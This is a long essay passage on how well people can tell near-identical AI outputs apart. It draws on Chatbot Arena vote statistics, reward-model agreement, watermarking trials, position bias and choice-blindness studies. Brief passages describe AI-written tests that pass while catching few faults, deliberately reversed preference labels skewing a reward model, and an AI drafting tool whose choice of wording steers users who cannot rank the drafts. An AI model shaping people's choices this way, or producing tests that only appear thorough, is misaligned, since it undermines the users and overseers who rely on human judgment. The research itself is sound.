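Tests can reveal consequences that nobody has identified. For two programs, the simplest method is to run both on the same inputs and show the person only the cases where the results differ. In the aircraft example, the programs disagree only when an aircraft has reached one limit but not the other. A person who knows aviation can then say which result is right without comparing the code.

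Whether tests reveal a difference between two programs depends on the inputs. If the programs differ on a share *s* of possible inputs, *n* random tests will all miss the difference with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. When *s* is 1%, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time and 300 miss it 5% of the time. Some differences are much rarer. For example, a calendar program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is correct for all years from 1901 to 2099 but fails in 2100. Tests on current dates would never find that fault, but Claude found an error in the same rule every time by reading the code.

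Passing tests can also give false confidence. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that tests written by AI systems often ran and passed but caught fewer faults than tests written by people. Some of the supporting evidence dates from late 2025, and current systems may do better. The review also found that AI was better at flagging possible bugs than at establishing which ones were real, so a person given a long list of warnings may still have the harder task of deciding which to believe.

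Simulation lets people compare robot controllers by what they do, as tests do for code. A controller may be a neural network, and nobody could choose between two networks by reading their parameters. Nadagouda and colleagues note that a small change to a controller's settings can have a large effect on movement in one range and little effect in another, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. People can judge videos of the movement instead, and Kadokawa and colleagues' participants did so in about seven seconds per pair. However, people watching a video of two robots crossing a flat floor can't tell which one would fall on ice.

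None of these studies compares people's choices between nearly identical programs or plans with and without such aids. A simple experiment could pair a sound version with one containing a planted fault and ask participants to choose between them using plain text, highlighted changes or a table of differing test results. If an aid raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, about 150 independent choices in each condition would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. The experiment would also need pairs without faults, because an aid that draws attention to harmless changes could make people confident about choices that don't matter.

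## Records from live platforms and training data

Public websites and AI developers already hold records of millions of choices between AI outputs, but nobody controlled how much the outputs in each pair differed. One of the largest public records comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a request, read answers from two models side by side and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". They see the models' names only after voting.

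Arena has no separate measure of which answer is better, so any estimate of the quality gap has to come from the votes. The votes show how often one model beats another, but plotting accuracy against a gap calculated from the same votes would be circular.

### How often votes are close to even

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, counted the comparisons in which each side won between 40% and 60% of the votes that named a winner. Lee dropped all other votes.

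| Outputs | What one comparison covers | Minimum decisive votes | Within 10 points of even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena answers | two models, many requests | 200 | 6 of 34 (17.6%) |
| Images | two models, one request | 10 | 710 of 5,016 (14.2%) |
| Code | two models, many requests | 10 | 27 of 66 (41%) |

If all voters shared one scale of quality, a 60% win rate would correspond to a gap of 0.38 JNDs in Thurstone's model. All these comparisons would then be well below the threshold.

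The three percentages are not comparable, mainly because they use different minimum numbers of votes. Ten votes count as close to even if they split 5–5 or 6–4. Two equally good options would split this way 66% of the time, and a pair one JND apart would do so 22% of the time. Some of the image and code comparisons in the last column may therefore involve clear preferences, and some real near-ties are probably missing from it. With 200 votes, the standard error is only about 3.5 points, but the Arena figure covers just 34 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 34%. The code figure has a further problem, since Lee describes ten models, which can form only 45 pairs.

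The 34 pairs are also a selected group. Half of them split 82 to 18 or more unevenly, and Lee explains that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. The margin after 50 votes closely matched the final one, so extra votes did not push pairs towards or away from an even split, but this does not show how pairs with few votes would have split if they had received more. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a log of 1.8 million Arena votes in which 2,650 pairs had at least 50 decisive votes, so Lee's 34 pairs are a small part of the site's record.

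Visitors also select themselves by deciding whether to vote. The French government runs a similar site called Compar:IA. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports 641,277 conversation turns from the site, with about 208,000 reactions. Its analysis keeps 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations. Many turns have no reaction because the person carried on talking, but people who see no difference may also be less inclined to vote.

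Dropping ties makes preferences look stronger. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 80 call it a tie, 12 choose A and 8 choose B. Among the 20 who preferred one answer, 60% chose A. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A's share is 52%.

### What a tie vote means

Rating systems usually treat a tie as a sign that two models are about equally good. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper in which ties become more likely as two scores get closer, as they do in the "about equal" model for robot movements.

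Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of Arena votes, in which 30 to 40% of votes were ties. They ran the votes in order through four rating systems, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Normally a tie moves the two ratings closer together. Skipping the updates for ties improved prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5 to 3%, depending on the system, while skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

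The improvement is small, and it doesn't prove that ties contain no information about the models. A system that moved the ratings by a smaller amount after a tie might do even better. But ties seemed to depend more on the request than on the models. Among 3,000 requests that GPT-4.1 rated for difficulty and subjectivity, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest and 35% more likely on the most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that ties were slightly rarer for the pairs furthest apart.

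If someone asks for the capital of Norway and both models answer "Oslo", a tie is the right verdict, but it gives little evidence about which model writes better letters.

In Lee's data, by contrast, ties were more common when the decisive votes were close to even. The median share of ties was 21.1% for those pairs, compared with 11.4% across all 34 Arena pairs. The two results may be compatible, because Lee looked at direct votes between a few pairs with widely varying margins, while Tang and colleagues compared ratings calculated from votes against many opponents.

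Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, assume that people vote "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below an acceptable standard. A voter can therefore reject both answers even if one is much better than the other. They studied 1.26 million votes on models whose versions never changed. In 14 pairs of models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

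The rise also appeared among voters the researchers could follow over time, so harsher new visitors don't fully explain it. Yet the share of ordinary ties did not change, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The voters had apparently become harder to satisfy but no worse at ranking answers. Researchers who counted "both are bad" as a tie would have found more ties and might have wrongly concluded that people had more trouble telling the models apart.

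### Votes between versions of the same model

Arena also works as a blind test of successive versions of a chatbot. In the log that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% of votes between unrelated models. The ties appear to include votes for "both are bad".

When voters did pick a winner between two versions, they agreed more than the models' ratings predicted. Bakshi and colleagues modelled this by multiplying the predicted log-odds by a constant, which they estimated at 1.37 for versions of the same model. This raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, yi-large-preview's predicted win rate against yi-large was 55%, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

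The moderate utility model of He and Natenzon predicts this pattern, because errors in judging shared features cancel. In Thurstone's model, a multiplier of 1.37 implies that a voter's errors about two versions correlate at about 0.47, if errors about unrelated models are independent. Bakshi and colleagues also found that similar wording and formatting predicted decisive voting better than similar meaning did.

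The size of the difference between the votes and the ratings depends on how ties are counted. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides reduces the multiplier from 1.37 to 1.19. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multiplier was 1.24 with ties dropped, and the confidence interval extended to about 1. The researchers also could not rule out that differences between voters cause the pattern. If some people like a style that two versions share and others dislike it, both versions will do well with the first group and badly with the second, even if nobody's errors cancel.

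Similarity between models therefore seems to make Arena voters call more ties, but also to make those who name a winner agree more than a simple statistical model would predict. Like separability, though, this relationship describes pairs of models, and two versions of a model can write quite different answers to the same request.

### Guessing or disagreement

When each person votes only once, an even split can't show whether people were guessing or had opposite tastes. Si raised this problem about group choices. Suppose 1,000 readers each choose between the same two drafts, and 500 pick each one. The table shows what to expect if the same readers choose again a week later with the drafts in reverse order.

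| | Everyone guesses | Half firmly prefer each draft |
|---|---|---|
| Picked A the first time | 500 | 500 |
| Picked A both times | 250 | 500 |
| Picked B both times | 250 | 500 |
| Changed their pick | 500 | 0 |

Real readers will usually fall between these extremes. If 62.5% of readers make the same pick twice, a quarter of all readers may have firm preferences while the rest guess. Alternatively, every reader may have a moderate preference, with half choosing A 75% of the time and half choosing B 75% of the time. Both explanations predict the same totals whether each reader votes two or three times.

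Collecting four votes from each reader can help show whether some readers have firm preferences while the rest guess, or everyone has a moderate preference. If a quarter of readers are firm and the rest guess, 37.5% of readers will split their votes 3–1, compared with 46.9% if everyone has a moderate preference. With about 110 readers, that difference is two standard errors, provided that readers don't just repeat answers they remember.

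On Arena, an even split can also arise from differences between requests. If model A writes better code and model B writes better poems, and visitors ask for each equally often, the models could tie overall even if no one guessed. Lee tried to measure how much preferences varied between requests, but in the Arena data almost every request appeared only once for a given pair of models. With only one vote, there is no way to tell how a second vote on the same answers would turn out. Lee's calculation therefore puts the variation within a request at zero and counts any guessing as a difference between requests.

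The most useful addition would be repeated votes by the same person on the same answers, in reversed order, with some catch pairs, as in the similarity ratings that Qiu and colleagues collected. Arena's log identifies voters by a code based on their internet address, though several people may share an address. Chen and colleagues used this code to follow voters, and researchers could use it to check whether a voter who once chose model A over model B tends to do so again. That would show whether the voter has a stable taste for one model's answers, but not whether they could rank two particular texts.

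*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people moved through two answers before choosing. Going back and forth between the answers at least twice was more common among people who disagreed with each other, and the paper interprets this as indecision. Rereading was more common among those who agreed. Firm, opposite tastes alone would not obviously explain the extra switching, so some of the disagreement probably came from uncertainty. But people with firm tastes may also switch often when the answers are complicated.

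### Preferences with a stated strength

Developers also collect choices to train reward models, which score answers by predicting what people will prefer. Some developers also ask people how much better the chosen answer is. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports how often Meta's two reward models agreed with annotators' choices at each stated strength of preference. One model was tested on choices about helpfulness and the other on choices about safety.

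| Annotator's description of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model agreed | Safety model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All choices | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The table measures how well a 2023 reward model predicted people's choices, not how accurately people chose, although it resembles a psychometric function. If annotators chose at random whenever they saw almost no difference, even a perfect judge of quality would agree with them only half the time. If they were always right in those cases, the reward model's errors would explain the 54.7%. The figures are compatible with either explanation or a mixture.

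The preference strengths that annotators state don't measure the difference in quality between answers either. In Thurstone's model, a person comparing two equally good answers will occasionally get a strong impression that one is better, and may call it "significantly better". Sorting choices by stated strength therefore sorts them partly by the annotators' errors.

Asking people to repeat a comparison gives more direct evidence about their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot answers three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and used only the strong ones to test their models.

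Slight preferences were probably still more consistent than guesses. Participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat the choice in the 58.6% figure. If someone gave that answer to a fifth of pairs at random and otherwise guessed, only 40% of their choices would repeat. However, the two rates come from too few people to establish a threshold, and stable habits could have raised both.

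Stated strength made a large difference in these records, but similarity between answers made little difference in another set. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared the predictions of reward models and AI judges with 16,038 Arena votes by 6,120 people, excluding ties. The best combination of judges agreed with 68.59% of all votes and 68.15% of votes on similar responses. The best single reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.56% and 65.84%, respectively. On similar responses, agreement fell by no more than 2.2 percentage points for any of the 29 systems, and it rose slightly for six.

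Agreement would probably have fallen further if the similar responses had seemed much closer in quality to the voters. Excluding ties may have prevented this by removing many cases where voters saw no difference. Similarity may also have reduced voters' errors along with the quality gap. We can't tell which happened from these numbers, or from Meta's, because they record agreement with a single vote on each pair.

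Frick and colleagues produced other material that could help measure people's accuracy. They had a model answer the same question 32 times and checked each answer automatically, for example by running its code. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same model, so each pair had a known quality gap. They tested AI judges and reward models on these pairs. Giving the same pairs to people would show how often they choose the correct answer when both come from one source, although labeling answers only as correct or incorrect gives just one size of difference.

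### Watermarked answers in a live chatbot

The largest comparison of this kind tested a change that users were not supposed to notice. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method for marking text so that software can later recognise it as AI-written.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and draws one at random. SynthID-Text, a watermarking method, draws many candidates from the same probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score, and the higher score wins each match. Software with the key can later check whether a text contains unusually many high-scoring tokens. In the version used for the experiment, each token is as likely to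 appear as it would be without the watermark, averaged over the possible scores. The method therefore changes which answer a user gets but should not make answers better or worse on average.

Google sent a random share of requests to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to the ordinary version. Over about 20 million responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked version, but neither was statistically significant.

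The precision of this result depends on how many people gave a rating, which the paper does not report. If users rated 1% of the responses and 80% of their ratings were positive, each version would have about 100,000 ratings. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would then be about plus or minus 0.35 percentage points, which would rule out all but a small average effect on ratings.

Comparing average ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers reveals much less about what an individual can perceive. Each user rated one answer without seeing the alternative, so nobody could compare the two. An average can also hide opposite effects. If the watermarked answer were one JND better on half of all requests and one JND worse on the other half, readers who saw both would pick the better answer 75% of the time, but the average ratings could still be equal. A small group of sensitive users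 could also go unnoticed. If 1% of raters disliked the watermark enough to give 10 percentage points fewer thumbs-up ratings, the overall rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

Dathathri and colleagues also had raters compare a smaller model's watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions side by side. They found no significant preference on overall quality or on four narrower measures, such as correctness. Raters saw both answers, but they judged which was better, and the result is again an average. They could have clearly preferred one answer in most pairs and still chosen each kind equally often.

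Watermarking has since spread. *Watermark Claims Under Test* reports that Anthropic announced a marking system based on SynthID-Text as the default for models released after 2 August 2026. No company has published a deployed system's answers to the same prompts with the watermark on and off, so *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reran the comparison on two open models with 500 questions. The judge called most pairs a tie, and the watermarked answers had overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5% on the two models.

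The rerun included a second ordinary answer to each question as a control. Watermarked and ordinary answers were as similar in meaning as two ordinary answers were, to within half of one percent. A reader might therefore see many differences between a watermarked answer and an ordinary one, but would probably see about as many between two ordinary answers.

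## What decides the pick when no difference is perceived

People who can't tell which of two answers is better will split evenly only if nothing else favours one of them. Often something does, such as an answer's position on the screen, so a pick can be predictable even when it is unrelated to quality. If a tenant choosing between two equally good letters always takes the one on the left, anyone who knows this habit can predict the pick but can't use it to judge the letters' quality.

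### The identical stockings

The American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known demonstration in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most.

When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected the choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people may have carried over a habit of "shopping around", looking from left to right and holding off choosing until they had seen the later items.

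Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani give the full percentages for the stockings in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, and these correspond to about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If every position had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about one time in 70. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments. But in a companion study of four different nightgowns, 378 people also chose the right-most item more often than chance would predict.

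The table compares the stockings with two other settings that Nakajima and colleagues describe.

| Identical items | Left-most | Second | Third | Right-most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |
| Japanese supermarket shelves | 21% | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| Mock shop, using the right hand | 8% | 8% | 22% | 62% |
| Mock shop, using the left hand | 63% | 17% | 13% | 7% |

In the mock shop, the experimenters put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, which led people to reach with the other. Changing the reaching hand reversed the bias, so the preference for the right in that setting probably came more from reaching than from looking.

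Other experiments did not consistently find a bias to the right. When an earlier researcher counted what Californian shoppers took from four rows of identical products, 71% came from the middle two. Nakajima and colleagues have no simple explanation for why Japanese shoppers differed. They also cite an experiment with athletic socks in which the bias to the right appeared only under time pressure. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found it only in one spatial arrangement. Position can clearly influence a choice between identical things, but we can't use the 40% for stockings to predict how often people would pick the right-most of four drafts on a screen.

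Philosophers also dispute what the stocking experiment shows about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people introspect on the process of deciding, not on its psychological causes, so failing to name a cause doesn't make introspection untrustworthy. Even if that is right, the stockings' position influenced the choice, and a chooser's sincere explanation would not have revealed it.

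### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how people explain their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

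Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they reported afterwards, which the researchers called choice blindness. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped faces as specific, emotional and confident as the reasons they gave for real choices.

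In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), another 80 people detected 27.5% of swaps, and an analysis of their words found very few differences between their explanations for swapped and unswapped choices. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people seldom noticed swaps of abstract patterns either and often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice.

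The 2005 experiment found no difference in how often people missed swaps between a set of similar face pairs and a set of dissimilar ones. The two sets were not extremes, though, with average ratings of 5.7 and 3.4 on a scale where 10 meant very similar. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds.

The main criticism is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people choosing between colour photographs on a computer. Participants objected to 56% of swaps at the time. After learning about the swaps, they looked at a sheet of all the pairs and identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, while wrongly picking out about 3% of unswapped pairs. Many had thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils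 also widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they did not object.

A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, gave weaker evidence that people notice swaps without saying so. Participants later identified 29% of the swaps they had not reported, compared with a false identification rate of about 9%. They may have missed some of the remaining swaps, or noticed them and forgotten.

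Johansson and colleagues had varied how alike the faces looked. The 2025 experimenters instead varied how far apart the pictures were in other people's ratings of beauty, which is closer to a difference in quality than in appearance. People reported fewer swaps when two faces had similar ratings, but the effect for colour photographs was not statistically significant. In both experiments, people were more likely to object when they had been confident in their choice, which fits the exam studies, where examiners' most confident choices were also their most accurate.

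### Swapping AI answers and preference labels

Wu (2026) applied the method to AI texts in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from a public training dataset. After four of the 20 choices, participants saw the answer they had rejected presented as their pick and were asked to justify it. They explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The chosen answer connected the name with the planet Venus. The rejected one wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. When the rejected answer was presented as their choice, the participant praised it as accurate and cited its statement about brightness.

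The 9% understates how many swaps people noticed. Nine participants who had not objected to any of their swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. Some justifications also matched the original answer instead of the one on the page. Participants saw only one answer while writing, so they could not compare the two.

A missed swap also doesn't prove that the original pick was a guess, because a reader may choose the better answer for a good reason and then forget which one it was. Showing the same pair again would test the choice itself. But Wu's experiment does undermine a common safeguard. A company that asks people to explain their picks may get fluent explanations whether or not the stated reasons produced the picks.

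Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Reversing a random 10% of the labels lowered the model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice. Reversing the 30% of labels on the closest pairs changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs, while reversing the labels on the clearest pairs changed it on 23%. Reversing every label on the closest pairs is harsher than guessing, because people who guess would get only about half of them wrong.

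Wu reversed a random half of the labels, which removed any information about which answer people preferred. The model trained on these labels still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39, so random labels don't guarantee a neutral model.

### How people read two answers

The 300 participants in *Tracing How Annotators Think* each compared ten pairs of chatbot answers, and three people judged each pair. The text stayed blurred until the reader moved the cursor over it, so the researchers could track which words each person uncovered and for how long.

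People reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% and the one they rejected in 25%. They also skipped more of the rejected answer, and most of the skipped words were near the end. If two letters differ only in the last paragraph, some readers may therefore choose between them without reading the part that differs.

Readers tended to agree with each other when they reread the answers and to disagree when they switched repeatedly between them. Perhaps a second look confirms a real difference, while repeated switching means the reader can't find one. But the average differences in rereading and switching were small, and people did not reread more when the two answers were closer in meaning.

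The researchers randomly assigned the answers to left and right and found no preference for either position (*p* = 0.593). If the test included all of the roughly 2,940 usable trials, the split was about 50.5% to 49.5%. Assuming the trials were independent, this would rule out an average preference for one position of more than about 2.3 percentage points from an even split.

### Why some studies find order effects

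Order also affects which answer people choose. In August 2009, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page.

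An earlier analysis of the same change found no significant effect, apparently because it combined all the data. *Tracing How Annotators Think* also reports one average over many pairs, which can hide an effect that is strong only for near-ties. Suppose readers see no difference in quality in 10% of pairs and choose the right-hand answer in 60% of those. If position has no effect on the other 90%, the right-hand answer wins 51% of the time overall, and 2,940 trials are too few to reliably distinguish that from an even split.

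Thurstone's model predicts that position matters less as the quality gap grows. Suppose a reader picks the left-hand letter in 60% of identical pairs. If the better letter appears equally often on each side, the same reader would pick the left-hand letter 58% of the time when the letters differ by one JND, 54% at two and 51% at three. Opposite position habits would also cancel out when averaged across readers, even if each reader relied heavily on position.

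*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that people who compared answers for a set of training data slightly favored one position, with preferences for the two positions differing by 5.1%. The cause is uncertain, because stronger models may have written more of the answers in the second position. Random placement rules out that explanation in the reading study.

The way people make a choice probably matters too. Someone who has to uncover two blurred answers word by word sees at least part of both. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two pieces of code while they work. They press Tab to accept the top one and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. The tool randomises the order so that neither AI model benefits from the easier position. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) kept only the votes for the second piece of code, since a programmer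 might accept the first without really looking at the other. It does not estimate how often that happens.

People can also favor longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons. Unlike position, length may reflect quality, as it may have when the lawyers chose between legal texts.

Labels and defaults can also settle a choice. Defaults tend to have more effect when people take them as a recommendation. If an interface preselects one draft or marks it "recommended", someone who sees no other difference has an easy reason to accept it.

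### Who decides below the threshold

When a person can't rank the options, whoever or whatever produces and presents them largely controls the result. Suppose the AI system writes "I intend to leave on 31 March" in three of the tenant's four drafts and "I will leave on 31 March" in the fourth. A tenant who sees no important difference and picks at random will send the weaker wording 75% of the time, because the system used it in three of the four drafts.

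The order of the drafts can matter as much as their wording. In the example below, 1,000 tenants each choose among the same four drafts, A to D, shown left to right. None of them can tell which draft is best, and their picks follow the percentages for the stockings. In the last two columns, 100 of the tenants can instead tell that A is best and always choose it, while the other 900 still follow the stocking percentages.

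| Draft | Nobody can tell, fixed order | Nobody can tell, shuffled | 100 can tell, fixed order | 100 can tell, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 250 | 208 | 325 |
| B | 170 | 250 | 153 | 225 |
| C | 310 | 250 | 279 | 225 |
| D | 400 | 250 | 360 | 225 |

With a fixed order, D gets 400 picks, and a company that looked only at the totals might conclude that tenants like it best. If the company shuffles the drafts separately for each tenant, each draft should get 250 picks, give or take about 14. The same 400 tenants still take whichever draft is on the right, which is no longer always D. Shuffling replaces D's systematic advantage with random variation, but the picks reflect no more human judgment than before.

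Shuffling can still be useful. If D is the only draft with the weaker wording, shuffling cuts the number of tenants who send it from 400 to 250, though none of them has decided to avoid it. Shuffling also makes existing judgment easier to detect. If 100 tenants can tell that A is best and pick it in any order, D still gets the most picks in the fixed order, which hides their preference. After shuffling, A gets 100 more picks than each of the other drafts.

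### Rejecting the whole set

A person can do more than choose from the options on the screen. The tenant can reject all four drafts, ask for a shorter letter, or write one without help. Programmers using the tool in *Copilot Arena* can ignore both pieces of code and keep typing. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of an early AI coding assistant, several programmers used only the useful parts of its suggestions, and one copied a single line from a longer piece of code.

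The tenant's ability to reject every draft counts against the claim that the machine decides everything. Four drafts may differ from one another by a tenth of a JND and still all be far from what the tenant wants. If none of them mentions the deposit, the tenant may notice at once and ask for a sentence about it. Rejecting the drafts then reflects the tenant's judgment, even if choosing among them would have been a guess. The request also adds content that none of the four drafts contained.

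To reject a whole set, a person has to judge whether any of the options is good enough. Some people can rank things but can't judge that, like the Physics examiner who ordered scripts well but graded them badly. The person also has to know what to look for. A tenant who doesn't know that "I intend to leave" might not count as notice has no reason to reject four drafts that all contain that phrase.
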